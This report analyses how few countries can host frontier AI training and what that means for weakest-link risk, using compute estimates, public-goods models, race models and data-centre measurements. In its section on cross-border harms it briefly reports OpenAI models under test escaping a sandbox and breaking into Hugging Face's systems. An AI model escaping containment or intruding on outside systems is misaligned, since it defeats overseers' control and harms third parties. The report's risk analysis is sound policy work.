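# How few countries can host frontier AI training, and what that means for weakest-link risk

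## What frontier training needs and what weakest-link risk is

Frontier training means training an AI model at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached at the time. In late 2026 it takes a hundred thousand or more specialised chips, enough electricity for a small city, billions of dollars of equipment, and people who know how to make all of it work on one job for months. Few countries have everything on that list. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places AI development in "a handful of countries", with the United States and China far ahead of the rest. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute. Most public figures on AI hardware trace back to its estimates, so agreement between two newspapers often means only that both used Epoch.)

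If a single badly run AI system could do damage all over the world, everyone's safety may depend on the least careful country able to produce one. This is a weakest-link risk, and it is why the small number of countries that can host frontier training matters. Whether frontier AI poses this kind of risk depends partly on what a training run requires and who supplies it.

### What one run takes

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the main phase of training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training software then changes the parameters to make the model's predictions slightly better, and repeats this process over an enormous quantity of text. Later phases refine the model's behaviour.

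Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, measured in FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines one FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers (roughly, numbers with a decimal point). Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released in September 2026, took nearly 10²⁷ operations. That is more than 50 million times the figure for GPT-1 in 2018.

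OpenAI did not publish that number, and outsiders have two main ways of getting at such a figure. One starts from the model. For the simplest common design, Info Data gives the rule

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. The six approximates the work of making each prediction and then passing the error back through the model. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a thousandth of Astra. Designs that use only some of their parameters at a time need a correction, and the leading developers no longer disclose N or D anyway. The other way starts from the machines: multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, the operations each can do per second, and the fraction of that speed they achieved in practice.

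OpenAI told reporters that it used more than 100,000 GPUs, the parallel processors on which most AI runs, for Astra at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's method, described in *Largest AI Data Center*, divides each chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second.

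By a rough estimate, a hundred thousand H100s working at an assumed 40% of their rated speed would take about 146 days to reach 10²⁷ operations. More precise arithmetic runs more slowly on these chips and would lengthen the time. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that the chips used for Astra belong to Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell line. Each is worth between two and three H100s, so two or three months might have been enough. That is roughly in line with Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, which found that leading models trained for more than 100 days.

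Power use can be estimated in the same way. The Texas site is presumably the one at Abilene, which Epoch AI puts at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts, about the average draw of the city of San Diego. A hundred thousand Blackwell chips would use roughly 160 to 240 of those megawatts, plus another 20–50% for cooling and other overheads. So Astra probably did not need the whole site, and the whole site could repeat a run of Astra's size in about two weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) likewise warns that one data centre can hold many jobs and customers at once. It also reports that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

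Epoch AI (2025) put the typical cost of a data centre at $29 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. At that price, the part of a data centre used to train Astra would cost roughly $6 billion to $10 billion, though the equipment remains useful after the run. An entire top-end site costs more. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle, the campus that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, at $35 billion.

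These figures cover only the final run, which is what "training compute" normally means. A developer also has to pay for the experiments it uses to decide which run to attempt, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on those. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly half of them serving customers, and has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. A country could therefore have the resources to host one frontier run without having anything close to what the company behind it needs.

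Staffing is the hardest requirement to quantify. Stanford HAI counts AI researchers and developers by country, but those counts give little indication of how many people a frontier training run needs or how many of those counted have worked on one. That experience probably matters more than headcount, and people take it with them when they change jobs.

These thresholds keep rising. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and it finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest training runs may be growing more slowly than fivefold a year. Grok 4, the largest run on record before Astra, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, so the record roughly doubled in a year. Still, a country equipped to train Astra today could be well short of the frontier in 2028.

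Electricity alone rules out few mid-sized countries as training hosts at the moment. By Epoch AI's comparison, 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the average load on the American grid, 2.5% of China's and 90% of Britain's. A run like Astra, at perhaps 0.3 gigawatts, would take about 1% of Britain's load. If training needed sites of several gigawatts, electricity would rule out most mid-sized countries. Developers are already building the first such sites, including Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin, which should pass two gigawatts in 2028.

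### Host, developer, operator, chip supplier

A frontier training run involves four parties, which may be from different countries. The host is the country where the data centre is located. The developer is the company or body that designs and trains the model. The operator runs the data centre or rents out its computing power, and the chip supplier provides the processors. News reports that a country "has" frontier AI tend not to specify which of these roles they mean.

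With Astra, all four roles are American except for chip fabrication, since TSMC of Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. A hypothetical training run based on real examples shows how the roles can be split between countries. Epoch AI lists a large AI data centre at Nusajaya in Malaysia that belongs to DayOne, a company headquartered in Singapore. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* records Google DeepMind, a leading developer, as British. Suppose a London laboratory of that calibre rented space at Nusajaya and trained a model there on Nvidia chips.

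| Role | GPT-6 Astra | The invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Host | United States | Malaysia |
| Developer | OpenAI (United States) | A London laboratory (United Kingdom) |
| Operator | Oracle (United States) | DayOne (Singapore) |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia (United States) | Nvidia (United States) |

There is no technical barrier to such an arrangement. A developer can work thousands of kilometres from its machines, because the speed of data transfer matters little for training or running language models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that even with a data centre on the Moon, the model's processing could take longer than the signal's journey. Renting is normal practice. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Anthropic rents a site called Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. A run might have two hosts, since developers short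 of time or chips can spread training over several sites, as Epoch AI suggests in its work on the length of training runs.

Each country involved in the invented run is a possible check on it, so it is a mistake to count every one as another weak point. Malaysia could refuse the permit, Britain could regulate the laboratory, and the United States could deny the chips an export licence. Any one of them could stop this run, so the most careful country decides the outcome, provided that it has the legal power and uses it. The developer can get around a refusal, however, if it can take the same plan to another country or buy from another supplier.

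### Harms that cross borders

A lot of the harm from AI stays in the country where people use it. If a hiring tool discriminates or a chatbot gives bad medical advice, that country can fine the seller or ban the product, wherever the model was trained.

Other harms don't depend on the victim using the product, and computer intrusion is the clearest example. Axios reported that OpenAI put Astra in the "critical" category of its own risk framework, meaning that the model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Axios also reported the disclosure, in July 2026, that OpenAI models under test had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for trials, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This is only one incident, and we can't infer from it how bad a worse one would be. But Hugging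 Face wasn't harmed as a customer, and the models were still in testing, so rules about which AI products may be sold would not have applied. The same intrusion could have reached a hospital in Lisbon or Nairobi over a network connection. People who worry about AI-assisted biological weapons make a similar argument, because an epidemic can spread beyond the country that trained the model.

A country that only buys AI has little control over weakest-link risk. It can set conditions for products sold at home, and if its market is large, it can use the threat of exclusion to change how a foreign developer behaves everywhere. Both measures work only on developers who want to sell there, so they can't stop a thief who has stolen the model or prevent a system from causing harm before release. The buyer should also strengthen its own defences, but they only limit the damage after somebody else's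 mistake, because the decisions about whether and how carefully to train the system are made in another country.

Weakest-link risk is even harder to contain when a model has open weights, meaning that its developer has published the parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it. Stanford HAI found that the most common form of release for notable models in 2025 was access through the developer's own servers (45 of 95 models), with unrestricted open weights second. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a model on its servers, but neither the developer nor the host can recall weights once they are public. People can then use the model to do harm even from countries that could not have stopped its training.

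### The sea wall

If each family in a low-lying village owns the stretch of sea wall in front of its land and decides how high to build it, a storm will come in over the lowest stretch and flood everyone, including the family that spent its savings on the highest. Only raising the lowest stretch would make the village safer, but that decision belongs to one household, which may be poor, careless or sceptical about storms.

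A weakest-link risk has this structure: everyone shares it, and its size depends on the least careful actor able to cause the harm. The last few words of that definition carry most of the weight for AI. A family with no land on the shore has no stretch of wall to neglect, and a country that cannot get a frontier system built has no comparable way of endangering the others, however lax its laws. That is the hopeful side of the high cost of training, since a short wall with few owners has fewer places to fail. (How much fewer depends on the mathematics, including how likely each owner is to be careless.)

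The comparison has limits. Water always comes over the lowest point of the wall, while a careless developer may be lucky for years. The village's only defence is the wall, but careful countries might also use their own AI to find and fix the flaws that a careless country's system would exploit. The better this defence works, the less the outcome depends on the weakest link. Countries can also reduce the risk from one another, for instance by withholding chips, whereas the families in the story can't work on each other's stretches of wall.

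In this report, a country is a link if its own decisions can determine whether a dangerous frontier system gets built. How many links are there? Do new hosts such as the Gulf states, where foreign companies are building very large data centres, add links, or do they only provide land and power while other governments make the decisions? If there are only a few links, is it easier for those countries to agree on safety rules and keep to them?

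The answer to the first question depends on which of the four roles is counted. By territory, there are two large hosts and many small ones. According to Epoch AI, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Ownership is more concentrated, with American companies controlling about 80%, as Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in the New York Times. Stanford HAI counted developers of notable models in seven countries and territories in 2025, but four of the seven produced only one model each, and a notable model may be far from the frontier. Counting the places that make the leading chips gives a number close to one, because almost all of them are made in Taiwan.

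## Formal models of how the number of hosts affects risk

Whether two hosts are safer than ten depends on how one country's care combines with another's. A careful country can make up for a careless one if safety depends on the total care taken, but not if it depends only on the least careful country. Economists analyzed both cases decades ago in the theory of public goods, such as flood protection or clean air, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to pay.

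### Sum, minimum and maximum

Let xᵢ be the effort that country i puts into safety, and X the safety that everyone gets. Three simple rules connect them:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Minimum, or weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Maximum, or best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

For a long time, economists modeled the level of a public good only as the sum of contributions. Hirshleifer introduced the minimum and maximum rules in a 1983 article. His follow-up, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), redrew the diagram that shows where two contributors end up under the minimum rule. His example of that rule was a dike around a circular island, as Arce and Sandler (2001) recount in *Transnational public goods*. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with a city under attack. A single wall may be as strong as the builders' combined work, or only as strong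 as its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters.

Hirshleifer found that countries' voluntary safety efforts fall short by less under the minimum rule than under the sum rule. Under the sum rule, a country can rely on its neighbours' efforts, and is more tempted to do so the more neighbours it has. Under the minimum rule, a country that drops below the others lowers everybody's safety, including its own, by the full amount of the cut.

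Varian's version of the model can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose each country values a safe outcome at 10 and loses 1 for each unit of effort it makes. The chance of failure is exp(−X), so each extra unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining chance. Under the sum rule, X is the countries' total effort. Countries acting separately add effort until the benefit to one country of a little more equals what that country loses by making it, 10 × exp(−X) = 1. This leaves a 10% chance of failure, however many countries there are. Two countries that pooled their interests would count the benefit to both, 20 × exp(−X) = 1, and stop at 5%. Ten would stop at 1%, so ten countries acting separately accept ten times the risk they should.

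Under the minimum rule, the same ten countries again stop at 10%, which is now also the best they could do together. Raising the minimum benefits all ten but requires all ten to do more, so the total benefit and the total burden are both ten times what they are for one country, and the balance between them is unchanged. There is no longer a shortfall, partly because the best joint outcome is worse than under the previous rule.

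Those ten countries were identical. If care instead costs one of them three times as much as it costs the rest, that country stops reducing its risk at a 30% chance of failure, and the other nine have no reason to go lower. The best outcome for the ten together would be a 12% chance of failure. Varian's general result is that reliability under the minimum rule depends on the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Adding identical participants therefore doesn't affect reliability, but drawing more participants from a mixed population tends to reduce it, because the lowest ratio among twenty is usually lower than the lowest among two.

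Payments between countries can help. With one ordinary country and one for which care costs three times as much, the pair would do best at a 20% chance of failure, but they end up at 30% when each decides separately. Moving to 20% gives the reluctant country a net loss of about 0.22 and the other a net gain of about 0.59, so both are better off if the other country pays the reluctant one any amount between those figures. In Hirshleifer's corrected diagram, the two countries likewise settle at the level the less willing one prefers, which is below the efficient level.

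These results assume that countries reach the highest level of effort they could sustain. Any level of matched effort up to that point is stable, including zero, because no country gains by exceeding the lowest contribution or by undercutting it. Hirshleifer placed the outcome at the top of the range, and Varian shows that countries would get there if they moved one after another, each seeing what the last one did. How real players behave is a question for experiments. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* shows that when countries don't know one another's costs, even the best equilibrium of the weakest-link game is inefficient. Governments rarely know what caution costs a rival, so Hirshleifer's optimistic result is probably closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

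### Weaker links

Few real problems follow a strict minimum. Hirshleifer gave a formula for the cases in between, which ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and adds them with weights:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, the formula gives the sum of the contributions. If w₁ is 1 and the other weights are zero, it gives the smallest contribution. When the weights fall gradually along the list, the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. Arce and Sandler similarly define a "weaker-link" good as one where an extra unit from the smaller contributor adds more benefit than the same unit from the larger one. Their examples include pest eradication and virus protection on a computer network.

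This probably describes many AI harms better than the strict minimum does, since careful countries can fix flaws before a careless country's system finds them. But it also makes free riding possible again. Arce and Sandler illustrate this with two players who can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. Both players receive the benefit shown in the table, no matter who contributes.

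| Contributions | Benefit to each, weak diminishing returns | Benefit to each, strong diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 1 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 8 |

With weakly diminishing returns, seven of the nine possible combinations are stable, including the one in which both players contribute 2 units and each comes out 4 ahead. With strongly diminishing returns, that combination is no longer stable, because either player can come out 4.5 ahead by dropping to 1 unit. If neither player chooses at random, the only stable outcomes have one player contributing 1 unit, for a net gain of 1, and the other contributing nothing, for a net gain of 3. So the ability of careful countries to compensate for a careless one helps at any given level of effort, but it may also reduce that effort.

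### From effort to probability

Nobody has a unit for safety effort, and people who worry about frontier AI usually talk about chances. Let pᵢ be the chance that country i causes a global disaster within some fixed period. It avoids doing so with chance 1 − pᵢ. If the countries' failures have nothing to do with one another, the chance that all of them avoid disaster is the product of those terms, and the risk to the world is

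R = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means "multiply over all countries". For a country that can't reach dangerous capability, pᵢ is zero. Its term is then 1 and drops out of the product.

The table applies this to three invented groups of hosts. In the middle column, a flaw shared by all the hosts has a 1% chance of causing disaster, and the rest of each host's risk is independent. In the last column, the failures overlap completely, so whenever a safer host fails, any riskier host fails too.

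| Hosts | Independent failures | A 1% flaw common to all | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 2% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Ten at 2% | 18.3% | 10.6% | 2.0% |
| Two at 2%, one at 10% | 13.6% | 11.8% | 10.0% |

If one careless host has a 10% chance of failure and two careful hosts have a 2% chance each, and failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 13.6%. The careless host adds about as much risk as five careful ones would, and reducing its risk helps most. Halving it lowers the total to 8.8%, while halving the risk at both careful hosts lowers the total only to 11.8%.

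Still, R is not strictly a weakest-link formula. Every host with a positive pᵢ adds to the risk, and ten careful hosts can be more dangerous than two careful ones plus a careless one. How much the number of hosts matters depends heavily on how correlated their failures are. The world's risk equals that of its riskiest host only when failures overlap completely, and in that case going from two hosts to ten raises the risk only if one of the new hosts is riskier than both of the original two.

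There are reasons to expect some correlation between hosts' failures. Developers use similar designs and the same few makes of chip, and their staff move between them, so a safety technique that everybody trusts might fail everywhere at once. The difficulty of making these systems safe also affects every host. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is easy and no host will fail, and a 10% chance that it is hard and each host has a 20% chance of failing. Each host then has a 2% risk overall, but the chance that at least one of ten hosts fails is 8.9%, less than half the 18.3% it would be if their failures were independent. This lower figure does not justify hosts copying one another's methods, since a common flaw could also raise every host's own probability of failure, pᵢ.

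The length of the period matters as much as the number of hosts. Two hosts that each have a 2% annual risk have a combined risk of 33% over ten years, the same as twenty such hosts over one year.

### Three tests for a link

The formula also helps to decide which countries to count separately. A country has to pass three tests.

A country counts as a link only if it can reach dangerous capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, with several of the programmes run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The country count may overstate the number of links, because a programme without a very large data centre has a pᵢ close to zero, at least until it gets one or steals a finished model.

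A government should have its own term in the formula only if it makes its own decision. If one government always follows another's ruling, the two make one decision, and giving each of them a term counts it twice. The risk also depends on whether each government can veto the run. Suppose that three governments each have a 20% chance of wrongly approving a reckless training run, and that their mistakes are independent. If the developer needs all three approvals, as with the London laboratory training in Malaysia on American chips, the chance that the run goes ahead is 0.8%. If one approval is enough because the developer can move to another country, the chance is 48.8%.

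One of the three tests is whether a host country's safety standard differs from the others'. Suppose the world carries out ten dangerous runs, each with a 2% chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 18.3% whether the runs all take place in one country or are split among ten. Spreading them out changes the risk only if some hosts take less or more care than others, or if having more hosts leads to more runs. The result of this test is the least permanent of the three, because a country that makes its own decisions can relax its rules next year even if they have matched the others' so far.

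### Races

So far pᵢ has been a fixed number. If countries or companies are racing, pᵢ may depend on how many rivals they have.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known model of how the number of competitors affects risk. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity e ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

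Take the case in which no team knows any team's capability, its own included. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. The trim also adds ε of risk in the one case in n in which the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at s = 1, if the formula gives more than that. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 2 and full enmity, two teams take every precaution and the risk is zero. Five teams bring it to 60%, and ten to 80%. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in this model, so the extra teams don't add extra chances of an accident, as they do in R. They do all their damage by making the others less careful.

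The result can go the other way if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In that case only weak teams gamble, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one wins. When μ is large enough, the chance of disaster is

(e × n − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1) × μⁿ)

At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, this comes to 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. The exception is narrow because it requires well-kept secrets and a technology in which skill matters far more than cutting corners.

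If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is Δ/e (or 1, if that is lower), where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams always mean more danger in this case too, because all teams draw their capabilities from the same range, so the top two tend to be closer when there are more teams. That assumption fits AI hosts poorly, since a newcomer two years behind the leaders doesn't change Δ and gives the front-runner no new reason to hurry. On this reading, a new host speeds up the race only if it lets a developer close in on the leader, and that developer may be a foreign one renting space there.

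Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on research into stronger systems. Each laboratory gets the whole benefit of pulling ahead but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 4.1%. Gan borrows the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from another group's scenario, so the model can't show that racing is that dangerous, but it can show whether more competitors raise or lower the risk. When Gan holds the industry's total hazard fixed for a given research effort, each laboratory still races harder as more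 join. When each newcomer brings its own hazard, the laboratories may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Gan also finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly. Under the formula for R, a country among many also gains little by giving up frontier training, even if no other country speeds up to take its place. With each host at 2%, the world's risk falls by half if one of two hosts stops, but only from 18.3% to 16.6% if one of ten does.

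*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the danger of a catastrophe won't stop the race, however large the catastrophe. If a player expects to suffer the same loss whether it or its rival causes the disaster, that loss cancels out when the player compares racing with waiting. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that the danger can stop the race. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, which improves steadily. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader stops and waits for safety knowledge to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

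The disagreement seems to depend on whether a player can lower the chance of disaster by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model a player can, because there are only two firms and the rival has its own reasons to avoid a disaster. They think their results might apply to the United States and China. The effect of holding back would presumably be much weaker with ten hosts, though their model doesn't cover that case.

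The two-firm model also reverses a 2013 finding by Armstrong and colleagues that danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and never see the consequences, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take. Firms that compete repeatedly can use it to check on each other. Frontier developers release several models a year and watch each other closely, so their situation is closer to the one Fudenberg and Koh describe.

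Rivalry can also lead governments to knowingly accept more risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind, and compares several powers doing this to "global Russian roulette". If each power independently had a 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19% with two powers and 41% with five.

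### The unilateralist's curse

More actors can add risk even when none of them is careless, hostile or in a hurry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, lowering temperatures worldwide.

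In their model, N agents all want what is best for the world. Each estimates the value of some action, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose that the action is in fact harmful and that each agent has a chance p of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This is the formula for R with the same p for everyone, except that p is now the probability of an honest error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody acts is 29% with two agents, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten. Even excellent average judgement in the group doesn't prevent this, because the most optimistic member decides.

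In frontier training, the action could be starting a run that most experts consider too dangerous, or publishing the weights of a model that can find unknown flaws in protected systems. The result holds only if each host can act alone and the hosts' errors are independent. Governments that read the same evaluations and consult the same experts will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the total risk towards that from one agent. Hosts also compete, so wishful thinking would probably bias their errors towards going ahead.

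Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents in this position be more cautious than their own estimates suggest, and that they become more cautious as their number grows. In one of their examples, an agent acting alone should proceed if its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should proceed only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. An agent needs to know only roughly how many others could act, but the others must be following the same policy.

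The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block something. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the veto in the UN Security Council as an example. A training run that needs permission from several countries is less likely to be reckless, but one excessively nervous government could stop a safe and useful run.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has a decent record, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that history doesn't clearly support conformity. This is a fair point about most actions, where the world can see the results and undo the bad ones. It is weaker for released model weights, which nobody can recall, or for a disaster of unprecedented scale, because the historical record includes only mistakes the world survived.

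### Is AI safety a minimum, a sum or a best shot?

Which of these models applies depends on what kind of public good AI safety is. The literature disagrees about this, mostly because "AI safety" refers to several different things.

AI Impacts (2016) took its categories from the economist Scott Barrett, who adds two kinds of good to Hirshleifer's three: coordination, where countries only need to do the same thing, and mutual restraint, where they need to refrain from something, as with nuclear weapons. AI Impacts classed the technical problem of making a superintelligent system safe as a "single best effort", like deflecting an asteroid, because one capable country could solve it and would have good reason to. It classed the political problem as mutual restraint, because any government in control of such a system would be tempted to keep the benefits for itself or its allies. It also warned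 that fear of a government doing so could start a race and undermine the technical effort. The analysis assumes that governments run AI development, but companies still do most of it.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, divide AI safety differently and apply all three of Hirshleifer's rules. They apply the sum rule to common standards for safety assessment, which need broad participation so that developers can't move to wherever the rules are lightest. They apply the minimum rule to basic safety capability and monitoring, because unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone. The best-shot rule covers breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended), since one discovery could serve all.

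This seems right, but a breakthrough protects people only if developers use it. If it makes models better and has no drawbacks, they will adopt it, and the best shot is enough. If it slows them down, every developer within reach of dangerous capability has to accept the delay, and safety depends on the weakest link again. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this drawback an "alignment tax" and predicts that rivals under pressure will avoid it.

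In a more ambitious version of the best-shot view, one careful leader protects everyone with defences that its own AI builds. Blomquist and colleagues make the milder argument that great powers may form what economists call a "privileged group", with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good even if nobody else contributes. They might supply it by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. Blomquist and colleagues also caution that powers acting separately could set off more racing.

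The idea is appealing because a single protector can greatly reduce the world's risk. In the earlier example of two hosts at 2% and one at 10%, the world's risk falls from 13.6% to 4.3% if one of the careful hosts builds defences that stop four out of five disasters originating elsewhere. Nearly half of the remaining risk comes from the protector itself, because its defences don't stop disasters caused by its own mistakes.

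Even if the leading country's AI is technically safe, dangers remain. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that people focus too much on AI systems escaping control, and that the basic problem is the power superintelligence would give to whoever has it, along with the lower barriers to making other dangerous technologies. A perfectly obedient AI would not protect against an owner with bad intentions. It would also do little to stop a second country from reaching the same capability later and using it to design a pathogen, unless the leader's defences happened to cover that too. A country that could reliably prevent all others from doing such things would have power over them that few would accept voluntarily, so its attempt to gain that power might well start the race.

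## Measurements of where AI computing power is located

The formulas for weakest-link risk depend on the number of host countries, but there is no public register of AI chips from which to count those countries. Researchers have worked out where the chips are from press releases, customs forms, building permits, cloud companies' catalogues and satellite photographs. Every method puts the United States far ahead and China second, but estimates of the gap between them vary. National shares are a poor guide to how many other countries could host a frontier training run.

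### Three estimates of national shares

The most direct method is to list AI supercomputers and add up their performance by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) does this for about 500 systems, using company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and records of notable AI models. Each system had to use chips suited to training large models, be on a single campus, and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it opened. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the listed systems' total performance and China had 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

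Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, based on a comparison with chip production and sales. They believe the rest is distributed in a broadly similar way, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If the dataset covers 15% of world capacity and three-quarters of that is American, the true American share could be anything from 11% to 96%. Google's in-house chips are one known gap, because Google says little about where it puts them. The dataset includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs, so coverage is better for the machines that matter most to weakest-link risk.

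Customs records avoid part of this problem because they track chips whether or not anyone announces a building. Taiwan makes nearly all the leading chips, so most countries' AI hardware has to cross a border. Epoch AI combined global customs data with figures for domestic production to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. But a customs form shows only which country a server entered, not which site it went to or whether anyone switched it on, and smuggled chips may appear under the wrong country. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total. Even at the top of its range, a rough calculation puts China's share at only around 15%.

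The third method measures electrical capacity. To estimate emissions, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres of all kinds and tried to identify those used for AI. They found good public evidence of AI use at only 181 sites, then used a statistical model to find other data centres with similar features, such as densely packed racks and liquid cooling. They gave borderline cases a weight of less than one. They estimated that the world had 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented capacity in 2024, of which the United States had 9.2 gigawatts, or 67%.

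Xie and colleagues also added up the expansion plans that companies have disclosed. These plans would bring world capacity to 48.5 gigawatts by 2030 and raise the American share to 73%. China would come second with 2.5 gigawatts and Britain third with 1.4. The ten largest national markets would have 93% of the total. Texas alone would have 12.1 gigawatts, nearly five times as much as China.

The Chinese figure is probably too low. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, projects 453 megawatts for Huawei's site at Wuhu and 351 megawatts for its site at Horinger, and lists a 118-megawatt site already running at Ulanqab. An Alibaba site at Zhangbei has 169 megawatts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek also plans a data centre of roughly one gigawatt at Ulanqab, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.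 Those five sites would total about 2.1 gigawatts, leaving very little of the figure for the rest of the country. Xie and colleagues discount plans that may not be completed, which could explain some of the difference.

Their ranking also implies that no country besides the United States, China and Britain will have more than 1.4 gigawatts in 2030. Yet in 2025 Epoch AI listed plans for three gigawatts in South Korea and five in Abu Dhabi. If either project is built at close to full size, Britain won't be third. So the 2030 projection is more reliable for the United States, where permits and utility filings are often public, than for other countries.

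### Why the figures differ

The three estimates of the American share (75%, 72% and 67%) are fairly close given how different the methods were. They are not fully independent, since several of Pilz's co-authors work at Epoch AI, which also made the customs estimate. But missing press releases and misleading customs forms would cause different kinds of error, so the agreement is some evidence that the American share is about 70%.

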